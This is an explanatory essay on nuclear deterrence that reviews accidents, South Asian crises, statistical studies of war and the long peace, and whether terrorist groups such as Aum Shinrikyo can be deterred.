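- On 25 October 1962, a guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and raised the alarm for sabotage. The figure was probably a bear. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for war instead, and pilots headed for the runway in fighters with nuclear weapons. An officer drove out and stopped them.
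- The next day, the Air Force launched a long-range missile from California on a test that it had scheduled before the crisis. Other missiles at the same base by then carried nuclear warheads.
- On 28 October, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Tampa, Florida. The operators had been running a training tape just as a satellite appeared over the horizon.

Safety measures can cause accidents. The B-52 that crashed in Greenland in 1968 had been monitoring the warning radar at Thule so that, if commanders lost contact with it, they could tell a Soviet attack from a broken telephone line. If the aircraft had hit the radar and one of its bombs had exploded, the accident would have looked like a Soviet attack.

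Waltz replied that none of these accidents led to war and that a country with a few dozen warheads can guard them more easily than one with thousands. Kristensen and colleagues' estimates partly support him, since India and Pakistan are thought to store nearly all their warheads separately from their missiles. In a crisis, however, they might hurriedly bring the two together. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) jokingly calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan needs to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. Even if the annual risk were higher than anyone would knowingly accept, a few decades could pass without a disaster.

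### India, Pakistan and the stability-instability paradox

Two countries may be more willing to start a small war if they are confident that it will not become a nuclear one. Political scientists call this the *stability-instability paradox*, which Glenn Snyder set out in 1965. Jervis doubted that the paradox would have much effect, because an attacker can never be certain that a small war will stay small.

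Both ideas can be partly right, as an example with invented numbers for India and Pakistan shows. Suppose that seizing some mountain posts is worth 1 to Pakistan and that a nuclear war would mean a loss of 100 for either country. If the operation carries a 0.5 percent risk of nuclear war, its expected loss is 0.5, so it looks worthwhile. India could respond with a full invasion, which would be worth 5 to India but might carry a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, an expected loss of 10. India therefore fights only a limited war. The small war is possible because escalation is unlikely at first and becomes much more likely if the stronger side uses its full power. Powell's model of limited war leads to a similar conclusion about the two countries.

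India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In the following months, Pakistani soldiers posing as militants crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied heights near Kargil. India drove many of them out with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but its government ordered its forces not to cross the line. Pakistan withdrew the rest of its soldiers in July 1999. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people.

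Waltz's supporters point to that restraint. Gerchicoff concludes that nuclear weapons are the most convincing reason Kargil did not become a full-scale war. Sagan's supporters answer that Pakistan's army planned the operation, and that the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, later claimed the generals had not fully informed him, which they dispute.

It is uncertain whether Pakistani nuclear weapons restrained India. Bailo and Goldsmith compare two specialists who disagree. Paul Kapur cites the Indian army chief, who said the government wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly thinks world opinion could not have restrained an angry country with an election approaching, and infers that fear of nuclear escalation did. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can show which of them is right.

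Later crises were less restrained. In February 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, Indian aircraft bombed a target inside Pakistan proper. Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and returned the pilot two days later. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India fired missiles at nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. Both sides then used drones and missiles on a large scale. On 10 May India struck several air bases, including one near the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan attacked Indian bases the same day, and the fighting stopped that evening after American officials telephoned both governments.

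These crises fit the stability-instability paradox better than Waltz's prediction of general caution. India and Pakistan have avoided a war on the scale of 1971, but they keep fighting, and their attacks have reached further into each other's territory. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) concludes from five crises that Cold War logic does not apply to the two countries. One difference is that Washington has repeatedly helped to calm their crises, while the superpowers had no stronger state to help them in 1962.

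A missile accident in South Asia also supports Sagan's argument about accidents. In March 2022 an Indian crew accidentally fired a cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before it crashed. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. The same accident on 9 May 2025, when the two countries were fighting, would have looked like part of an attack.

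### What the statistics can show

Political scientists have also studied the effect of nuclear weapons using data on many countries, usually divided into *pair-years*, each of which is one pair of states observed for one year. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) compared pairs with nuclear weapons to pairs in which neither state had them. When both states had them, war was much less likely but smaller clashes were more common, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. When only one did, both war and smaller disputes were more likely.

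An earlier analysis estimated that pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) reran that analysis and traced the result to a computational error.

The error arose because there were almost no wars between nuclear states to study. If a group has had no wars at all, a standard regression has no finite best estimate of the effect. A larger effect always fits the data slightly better, so the software stops at an arbitrary huge number. Bell and Miller used a method suited to such data and found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars.

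Nuclear weapons may have had an effect even where the estimated effect is not statistically significant. Bailo and Goldsmith's data for 1954 to 2010 illustrate how limited the evidence is. Their conflict scale runs from 0 for no conflict to a recorded maximum of 7.

| Nuclear states in the pair | Pair-years | Average conflict level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One | 51,484 | 0.04 |
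| Both | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Suppose similar pairs of states without nuclear weapons fight one war every 500 pair-years. If nuclear weapons made no difference, we would expect about two wars in 1,115 pair-years, with an 11 percent chance of seeing none. The record may in fact include a war, since Kargil passed the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths.

Bell and Miller also rejected the finding that nuclear pairs have more small clashes. The difference was no longer significant once they accounted for how often the two states had fought before getting nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, for example, had already fought three wars. Bell and Miller still found that pairs with only one nuclear state had more low-level conflict, though not more war. They think this is because new nuclear states widen their interests and quarrel with countries they had previously left alone. But *Does the Bomb Really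 Embolden?* finds that the increase in low-level conflict is less robust than they claimed.

Bailo and Goldsmith object that both studies compare nuclear rivals with pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey, which have little reason to fight and are almost always at peace. They built an artificial comparison for each of three rivalries (India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States) by combining other pairs of states that had followed a similar course before the weapons arrived. Only one of the three rivalries fitted the general prediction that nuclear weapons increase conventional conflict.

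Studies may also have missed some conflict by counting only direct clashes. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added indirect conflicts, which would cover Soviet and American support for opposing sides in Angola, and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflicts.

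## Whether nuclear weapons explain the long peace

The great powers have not fought a world war since 1945, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki that year. These two facts may have different causes, because two great powers could fight a war without using nuclear weapons, and a government could use a nuclear weapon against a country that has none.

The absence of great-power war is usually called the *long peace*, a name the historian John Lewis Gaddis gave it in a 1986 article. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel stress in *After the Hemoclysm* that Gaddis meant a relative peace, because he knew that the same four decades had included long and devastating limited wars. He was astonished that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war despite many provocations.

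Even this narrower claim depends on definitions. American and Chinese soldiers killed each other in large numbers in Korea, and Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots. Anyone who counts China as a great power in 1950 has to date the peace from 1953.

### What restrained the superpowers

A group of Harvard scholars suggested in 1983 that the leaders of 1914 would have drawn back from war if a crystal ball had shown them Europe in 1918. Nuclear weapons have a similar effect, because any leader can foresee how a nuclear war would end. The best evidence comes from crises. *Deterrence and the Cold War* (Lebow and Stein 1995) uses new documents and interviews to reconstruct what American and Soviet leaders discussed in 1962 and 1973. Fear of war restrained the leaders on both sides in both crises. In 1973, Brezhnev had already ruled out sending troops to Egypt when the United States raised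 its alert level.

It is harder to say how much of this fear was nuclear. McNamara later testified that Kennedy had worried mainly about a conventional war with the Soviet Union, while other advisers remembered a fear of nuclear war. But McNamara admitted that he had not known how to stop a conventional war from escalating, so the two fears were hard to separate.

The political scientist John Mueller argued that nuclear weapons made little difference. Leaders remembered the Second World War and knew that another war like it would be ruinous even without atomic bombs. He compared conventional and nuclear war to jumping from a fifth-floor and a fiftieth-floor window. The higher fall is more horrifying, but anyone reasonably content with life will avoid both. Mueller also thought that people in rich countries had stopped seeing war as an acceptable way to settle disputes. Spagat (2023), in *The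 Decline of Conventional War*, quotes his judgement that war was "apparently becoming obsolete, at least in the developed world". War has also disappeared between rich countries that have no nuclear weapons, which supports Mueller's argument.

The main problem with Mueller's argument is that the memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second, which began 21 years later. He blamed this largely on Hitler. His comparison also assumes that leaders know in advance how bad a war will be. They often expect a conventional war to be short and profitable, as Lebow and Stein say of Iraq in 1980 and Argentina in 1982. That mistake is much harder to make about a nuclear war.

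The peace may have lasted because neither superpower wanted anything enough to fight for it. Lebow and Stein conclude that both were fairly satisfied with the status quo, and that serious confrontations arose only when one of them thought its vital interests were under threat. If so, G, the gain from attacking in the inequality, was small, and the threat of retaliation may have made little difference because nobody was planning to attack. But a government may also accept the status quo because it has learned that it cannot change it by force. Soviet leaders, for example, might have been less patient about West Berlin if taking it had been safe.

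Waltz attributed the long peace to bipolarity as well as nuclear weapons, and at first considered bipolarity the main cause. Two stable alliances also made it clear which European countries each superpower would defend. Bipolarity ended in 1991 and the great powers have still not fought each other, so bipolarity was not necessary for the peace of the past 35 years. But for much of that time the United States had no equal, so these years provide little evidence about a world with several equal powers.

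Trade and democracy might prevent war because merchants would lose their markets and voters would lose their lives. They help explain why France and Germany, which fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, now seem certain not to fight a fourth. They cannot explain the restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union, because the two countries traded little and the Soviet Union was not a democracy. Gaddis even thought that the superpowers' economic independence from each other had helped keep the peace by giving them less to quarrel about.

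The statistical evidence on trade is also mixed. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* repeats an earlier study of whether trading with a country's allies makes a government less likely to fight that country. The effect was not statistically significant when the outcome was war rather than the smaller disputes in the original study.

### Why the United States did not attack during its monopoly

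The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons before 1949, so they cannot explain American restraint before then. For several years afterwards, it could have delivered few if any bombs to American cities.

Some Americans thought the United States should use this advantage while it lasted. *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014) describes the mathematician John von Neumann's case for an immediate attack. Von Neumann saw the rivalry as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

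The values used earlier for two vulnerable forces show what this view requires. Striking alone was worth −30, a simultaneous strike −70, being struck −100 and peace 0. With those values, a side that expects the other to wait should wait too. But if a government sees a 40 percent chance that a rival left alone will destroy it years later, peace today is worth −40. Striking is then better whether the rival waits (−30 against −40) or strikes (−70 against −100).

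The argument depends on that 40 percent. If the chance of a later attack is below 30 percent, waiting is again the better response to a rival that waits. Field takes the superpowers' restraint as evidence that people are not the purely self-interested calculators that game theory assumes. That may be true, but the presidents may also have thought a later war less likely than von Neumann did.

American leaders certainly considered attacking first. Field finds that support for a first strike reached well beyond the political fringe and that both Truman and Eisenhower took the idea seriously. In a 1953 memorandum, Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. Lebow and Stein therefore go too far when they write that American leaders never considered preventive war in the late 1950s and early 1960s, especially since officials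 examined a first strike during the Berlin crisis of 1961.

Several things held the presidents back. The United States had only about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and a large team needed about two days to assemble one. In 1949 a committee of senior officers studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. They expected it to kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or keep its army out of Western Europe. The risk of a Soviet invasion of Western Europe therefore helped deter the United States before Soviet missiles could threaten American cities.

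Preventive war also faced moral and political objections. NSC 68, the 1950 policy paper that called for a large American military build-up, rejected it partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. The years of American nuclear monopoly therefore count against the view that only the fear of nuclear retaliation can restrain a great power. They are weaker evidence for Mueller's argument, because an attack that could not win the war was unattractive anyway.

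### How deterrence provoked crises

Lebow and Stein distinguish the reality of deterrence from the strategy. The reality was that nuclear war would have been a catastrophe for both sides, which made leaders cautious. The strategy was the attempt to use that danger through arms build-ups, deployments and threats, and they argue that it often provoked the behavior it was meant to prevent.

Their main example is the lead-up to the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev's bluff about his missiles led Kennedy to build more American ones. American claims of superiority and the American missiles in Turkey then convinced Khrushchev that he had to protect both Cuba and the Soviet Union, so he sent missiles to Cuba. Each leader saw his own measures as defensive.

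Lebow and Stein also compared the nuclear balance with Soviet behaviour from 1947 to 1985. They asked scholars and former officials with varied political views to rank Soviet challenges by gravity. If American superiority restrained Moscow, the worst challenges should have come when the Soviet Union was strongest. Most came when it was weakest, in 1948–1952 and 1959–1962. A smaller peak followed in 1979–1982, when the two sides were about equal.

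This is good evidence against the idea that more American weapons produced better Soviet behaviour, but weaker evidence that the weapons caused the challenges. Germany's future was also unsettled in the early periods, and the quarrel over it might have been just as bitter with equal arsenals. Still, the pattern fits Lebow and Stein's conclusion that a small arsenal and a shared fear of war were enough. They compare deterrence to a strong medicine on which the superpowers "overdosed".

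### Why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki

Fear of retaliation can explain why the United States did not attack Moscow with nuclear weapons in 1970, but it does not easily explain why the United States did not use them against North Vietnam, which had none. The Soviet Union likewise used none in Afghanistan, and Russia has used none in Ukraine.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 to a *nuclear taboo*, a widespread belief that using them is wrong, whatever their military value. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), she traces how the belief grew. In 1945 few American officials objected to the bomb on the grounds that it was nuclear. During the Korean War they worried about world opinion, which some resented as an obstacle. By the Gulf War of 1991 most no longer considered nuclear use a serious option. A taboo can therefore make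 nuclear use politically damaging, or it can keep the idea from coming up at all.

Schelling's focal point, in which each side avoids nuclear weapons because it expects the other to, could produce the same behaviour without any moral feeling, and so could military judgement. In 1967 scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage in Vietnam and might expose American bases to nuclear attack if the Soviet Union or China supplied the other side with such weapons. Colin Powell, the top American military officer in 1991, later wrote that his staff had found it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage a single Iraqi armoured division in the desert.

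A taboo is difficult to separate from these practical reasons, because officials who find an option repugnant may also look for practical arguments against it. The surveys described earlier, in which about half of Americans accepted a nuclear strike that worked better than the alternative, suggest that the taboo is weak among the public, though officials seem more reluctant. Tannenwald's explanation is most convincing for wars against non-nuclear opponents. It does little to explain peace between the great powers, which could have fought each other with conventional weapons without breaking any taboo.

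### Is there a long peace to explain?

Wars vary enormously in size, so a few quiet decades may mean very little. The median war between states since 1823 killed about 7,900 soldiers, while the Second World War killed more than 16 million. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested whether the years since 1945 differ from what chance alone would produce, and *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates the analysis.

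The data cover 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. Clauset called a war "large" if it was in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars begun | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| of which 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

He then simulated histories in which nothing had changed, keeping the real starting dates of the 95 wars but giving each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. About 62 percent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. On the same assumption, the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War within a century is about 43 percent. If large wars stay as rare as they have been since 1940, the pattern will take another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant.

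The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He fitted a curve to the sizes of wars before and after the Second World War and could not show a change in its slope, which measures how quickly wars become rarer as they get bigger. By Clauset's estimate, wars above any given large size are only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that size. Braumoeller's project page, *Trends in International Warfare*, adds that extremely lethal wars are no less likely today than in the 1930s, but that how often states start conflicts depends strongly on the international order.

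One reason for the long tail may be that wars between states can keep growing. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) found that civil wars tend to become less intense once they are very large, while wars between states remain at risk of further escalation.

Clauset's figure of 62 percent comes from a lenient test, which counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. His data can also be used to compare the periods before and after 1940 directly. If the rate of large wars never changed, each of the 24 had a 64/181, or 35 percent, chance of starting in the later period, and five or fewer would do so about 10 percent of the time. This suggests that the rate fell after 1940 but does not prove it.

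Clauset did not test wars between great powers separately, but the same method applies to them. The European great powers fought at least six such wars between 1815 and 1945. If the rate had stayed constant from 1815 to 2025, the chance that all six would fall in the first 130 of those 210 years would be (130/210)⁶, or about 6 percent. Both calculations understate the role of chance, because they divide the record at a date already known to precede a quiet period. Even so, chance is a less plausible explanation for the absence of great-power war than for the general decline in large wars.

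Later studies have mostly found more change than Clauset did. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) put the most likely break in the sizes of wars at 1950, though Hjort told the research magazine Apollon that it could also have been 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found breaks in the 1830s, around 1910, around 1950 and in 1994.

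Spagat and colleagues objected to the list of wars Clauset used, which includes early wars only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states. It therefore leaves out many colonial wars and makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. A newer list, Project Mars, contains 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. If wars had kept starting at the pre-1950 rate, about 82 would have started from 1951 to 2011, but only 49 did. The chance of so few at that rate was below 1 in 10,000. Among wars above the median size, 28 started when about 40 were expected, and the chance of so few was about 3 percent.

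Their results are ambiguous for the very largest wars, which are so few that the test would probably miss a real decline of 30 percent. War in general has therefore probably become less frequent, but nobody can yet show that the risk of a catastrophic war has fallen, and nuclear deterrence would matter most for those wars. The lists of wars also end before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which started a war far above Clauset's threshold.

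### How much was luck?

Eighty years without nuclear war is not strong evidence of safety. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 percent.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 2% |

The record makes a yearly risk of 5 percent very unlikely, but it barely distinguishes a risk of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent. Someone who began by thinking the last two equally likely should now be about 67 percent sure of the lower one. Yet over another 80 years, the chance of nuclear war would be 8 percent at the lower risk and 55 percent at the higher.

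The risk varied from year to year. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If it was one in three, those two weeks were as dangerous as 40 years at an annual risk of 1 percent. His estimate may have been much too high, but nobody can test it because the crisis happened only once.

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argued in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that officials and scholars too readily describe such escapes as successful crisis management. In his view, some ended well for reasons outside anyone's control, and some because people disobeyed orders or equipment failed. A government that mistakes luck for skill will take similar risks again. Dean Acheson, who had advised Kennedy to bomb the missile sites in Cuba, later credited the crisis's peaceful outcome to "plain dumb luck".

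Others see the same near misses as evidence that the safeguards worked. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Defenders of the system can reply that the switch was there to prevent an accidental explosion.

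A long list of harmless incidents shows that no single one was very likely to cause a nuclear war, but it only loosely limits the risk each one carried. If each of 20 independent incidents had a 14 percent chance of causing a nuclear war, there would still be a 5 percent chance that none did. Luck and deterrence are also compatible explanations, since deterrence can explain why no leader chose a nuclear war and luck may explain why none began by accident.

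### What one history can show about the conditions

Most of the eight conditions developed over the same period. Between about 1960 and 1972, the superpowers built secure nuclear forces, launched reconnaissance satellites, set up a hotline and agreed to their first limits on missiles. The years that followed were calmer, but because these changes came so close together, we cannot tell which of them helped, or whether settling the main disputes in Europe mattered more than all of them.

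The 1950s passed without nuclear war even though several of these conditions were missing. Bombers stood unprotected on their bases, neither side could count the other's missiles, and leaders had no direct line. The conditions were therefore not strictly necessary for peace in that decade, but they could still have been very important. If their absence had raised the risk of nuclear war to 5 percent a year, the chance of getting through ten years without one would still have been about 60 percent.

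Comparing other pairs of nuclear states helps little, because there have been so few. The best remaining evidence is what leaders said and did when they thought war was close, and it supports some conditions of stable deterrence more than others. Records from 1962 and 1973 show that leaders feared for their countries and feared losing control of events. Lebow and Stein found that Kennedy and Khrushchev paid little attention to the military balance when they judged whether the other would fight, and that Kissinger and his colleagues did not mention the balance when they answered Brezhnev's threat in 1973.

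## Which conditions are missing with small groups

The leaders who drew back from war in 1962 and 1973 had countries to lose. A small group, or one person with access to a laboratory, may have much less to lose and still be able to kill many people. Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003) argued in *The Ecology of Terror Defense* that threats of retaliation can no longer be the main way to contain such enemies. Terrorists are often hard to find and own little worth destroying. Their camps and weapons are mostly tools for further attacks, so losing them hurts a group less than losing a city hurts a government.

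The table applies five conditions of deterrence to three kinds of attacker. The entries are rough judgements, and individual cases vary.

| Condition | Group that governs territory | Clandestine group | Lone attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something to hold hostage | Present | Partial | Partial |
| Desire to survive | Present | Partial | Partial |
| Attribution | Present | Partial | Absent at first |
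| Channel for threats and assurances | Present | Partial | Absent |
| Control over members | Partial | Partial | Present |

A group that governs territory has offices, revenue and a population it wants to keep. A clandestine group has members, money and a cause, and a lone attacker has little to lose besides life, freedom and perhaps a family. The political scientist Robert Pape describes many terrorists as "willing to die, and so not deterred by fear of punishment", but the leaders who send them often take great care to stay alive.

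Attribution is easiest when a group wants concessions, because it can't win them by attacking anonymously. An attacker who only wants to kill people has no reason to claim responsibility, and a germ, unlike a missile, leaves no visible trail back to whoever launched it. After a nuclear explosion, laboratories could trace the source of the material by comparing the debris with known samples, but only if they had the right samples.

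A government can threaten everybody through its criminal law, but it cannot negotiate with, or reassure, a person it has never heard of. Deterring a group also requires a leader who can make the members obey. A lone attacker is easier to deter in this one respect, because he has nobody else to control.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo had more to lose than most violent groups. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, around two dozen properties and an undisputed leader, Shoko Asahara, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. About a dozen people close to him carried out its crimes.

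On 20 March 1995, five members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo punctured bags of sarin, a nerve agent, on trains heading for Tokyo's government district. The Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* reports 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured.

Asahara's immediate reason for the gas attack seems to have been to obstruct the police, though many people assumed that he was trying to start the apocalypse he had prophesied for years. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) reports police evidence that the sect's leaders had learned of a coming raid. The police were looking for a man the sect had kidnapped and killed. The leaders expected the attack to disrupt the investigation, delay the searches and give them time to flee or destroy evidence.

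Aum Shinrikyo had already delayed a court ruling with a similar attack. In June 1994, its members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, beside a dormitory where three judges were staying. The judges were about to rule on a fraud case against the sect. All three fell ill, and the court postponed its decision. The attack killed seven people, and police first suspected a local man who kept chemicals at home.

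Nobody had made a serious attempt to deter Aum. In 1989 its members murdered a lawyer who opposed the sect, his wife and their baby son, and the police did not solve the crime until after the subway attack. In July 1994 police went to the sect's compound because of a strange smell, but they dropped the matter when the sect refused to let them in. Japanese specialists told the Senate investigators that such inaction had given the sect a "delusion of invincibility".

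An earlier episode suggests that the threat of punishment could influence the sect. In autumn 1990, police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. By Bleek's account, the sect took this to mean a raid was imminent and dismantled its chemical and biological weapons facilities, which the police knew nothing about. It resumed the work in 1992.

Fear of the police led the sect to dismantle its weapons in 1990 and to use them in 1995. This was probably because in 1990 it could still hope to escape punishment by hiding the evidence, whereas by March 1995 it had many more crimes to conceal and expected a raid whether or not it attacked. Asahara was in the same position as Castro in 1962, who believed that the Americans would attack whatever he did. The threat of a raid gave Asahara no reason to hold back, because it came with no promise that he would be spared if he did.

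Asahara cared about his own freedom, and police found him hiding in a secret alcove in May 1995, the Los Angeles Times reported in 2001. But after the subway attack, his followers had little left to protect by behaving well. They planted a cyanide device at Shinjuku station on 5 May, while police were arresting members by the hundred, and four more around Tokyo in July. None of the devices worked. Aum is weak evidence that groups cannot be deterred, since nobody offered it safety in return for restraint. But it does show that having members, money and buildings to lose is not enough to deter a group.

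### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The notes inside ended with "Allah is great", and the letters to the senators had a fictitious return address at a school.

For years, investigators did not know whether they were looking for a state, a foreign or domestic group, or one person. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes an inquiry that took more than 600,000 hours of work and examined over 1,000 possible suspects. In 2002 the public learned that one of them was Steven Hatfill, a former Army laboratory researcher, whom investigators later cleared.

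They had meanwhile collected samples of the same anthrax strain from laboratories around the world. Spores from the letters grew into several kinds of unusual-looking colonies, and geneticists developed tests for four of the mutations involved. According to the CIDRAP news report *NRC*, eight of the 947 samples tested had all four mutations, and all eight apparently came from one flask or from material descended from it. The scientist Bruce Ivins kept the flask at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick.

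Investigators traced the spores to the flask in 2007, about six years after the attacks. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in February 2010.

The next year, a committee of the National Academies examined the science. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) had several reservations:

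- The scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.
- The genetic results were consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it, and the link was weaker than the Justice Department had stated.
- The same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture, a possibility that investigators had not rigorously explored.
- Preparing the spores could have taken anything from two or three days to several months, and the committee could not determine how much skill it required.

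The committee took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI replied that the whole investigation had decided the case, and that science was only one part of it.

A radar crew could work out where a missile came from within minutes, but this case took more than eight years and ended without a trial. If the Department was right about Ivins, retaliating based on the notes would have meant attacking the wrong people. The Department also argued that his life's work would fail unless something unexpected happened. On that theory, he stood to gain from the attacks only if nobody traced them to him, so his estimate of *a*, the chance of identification, would have mattered more than the severity of the punishment.

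### The case that groups can be deterred

The political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva argued in *Deterring Terrorism* (2006) that critics had given up on deterrence too early. They agreed that a threat of death may not stop a highly motivated attacker. But such people care intensely about their cause, and a state can often set it back without finding every member of the group, by aiding the government they are fighting, supporting a rival movement or blocking their fundraising.

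They also pointed out that a large attack requires an organization, including financiers, suppliers and sometimes a sponsoring state, and that many of these people are less committed than the attacker. These less committed people are easiest to deter early, when success is still uncertain. Suppose a financier values a successful attack at 100 and prison at minus 60. If the plan has a 5 percent chance of success when he is asked for money, his expected gain is 5, and a 10 percent chance of prison is enough to deter him. Once the chance of success reaches 80 percent, his expected gain is 80, and even certain imprisonment would not deter him.

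Trager and Zagorcheva's main evidence comes from the southern Philippines. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) was fighting for greater autonomy for the region's Muslims. It had let foreign militants train at its main base, reportedly at the request of al-Qaida's leader, Osama bin Laden. The Philippine army overran that base in 2000, but the group kept fighting.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States and the Philippines tried a conditional threat. If the MILF kept its links with al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian militant network, the United States would list it as a terrorist organization and withhold $30 million in aid from the area. If it cut those links, talks about autonomy could continue. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of the two networks. It later gave the army intelligence on kidnapping gangs in MILF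 territory.

The American and Philippine governments used force against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group that funded itself mainly through ransoms. In 2002, about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers took part in an operation that killed several hundred of its members. But most of the leaders survived, two of the three hostages died, and the group moved to another island and began a series of bombings.

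The comparison supports conditional threats, but two groups are too few to prove much, especially when one wanted autonomy and the other mostly wanted money. Peace talks with the MILF had also begun before the American threats, and the group's cooperation was limited. In January 2015, police commandos killed a Malaysian bomb-maker linked to Jemaah Islamiah who had been hiding in an area where the MILF was strong. Forty-four commandos died in the fighting that followed, which was partly against MILF fighters. Either the MILF's leaders had sheltered the bomb-maker or they did not fully control their men.

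Groups that hold territory are the most like states. In 1996 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon to break Hezbollah, the Shia movement that was fighting its occupation there. About 400,000 people fled, but Hezbollah kept firing rockets. In the agreement that followed, Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel and its local allies promised to spare Lebanese civilians. This brought ten years of partial restraint, which was more than Israel had achieved by force. Trager and Zagorcheva wrote that the arrangement had generally held, but a few months later, in July 2006, Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid, and a month of war followed.

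Deterrence cannot work against highly motivated attackers whose aims are the exact opposite of the state's, because there is no outcome both sides would prefer to fighting. Trager and Zagorcheva thought that, for the United States, only parts of al-Qaida fit this description. A threat may make even such a group wait, but the group may use the time to prepare something worse.

A state that faces several groups may not have the resources to punish them all. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that it threaten to concentrate its punishment on whichever group proves most dangerous, so that each tries to be less violent than the others. This might work with five known groups, but it is no use against thousands of people the government cannot identify.

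### The problem of numbers

Suppose there are N people or groups able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a small chance p of doing so in a given year regardless of any punishment. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one attack is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

The table takes p as one in a million. This number is invented, and nobody knows the real one.

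| Number of actors | Chance of an attack within a year | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0009% | 0.05% |
| 2,755 | 0.3% | 13% |
| 180,000 | 16% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

Such a risk would be negligible with nine actors, the number of nuclear states today, but with a million equally restrained actors, an attack in any given year is more likely than not. A stronger threat of punishment would not reduce this risk, because p includes only attacks that punishment cannot prevent.

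The two middle rows come from *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), which is about engineered plagues. If making one required only knowledge of genetic techniques, and 180,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization with one, civilization would have an even chance of lasting 3.8 years. If it also required a lot of money, so that only 2,755 organizations could do it, the figure would be 251 years. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses a similar model and estimates that civilization would last decades to centuries. All these results depend on p, the assumed annual chance for each person or organization. If p is ten times smaller, civilization lasts about ten times as long.

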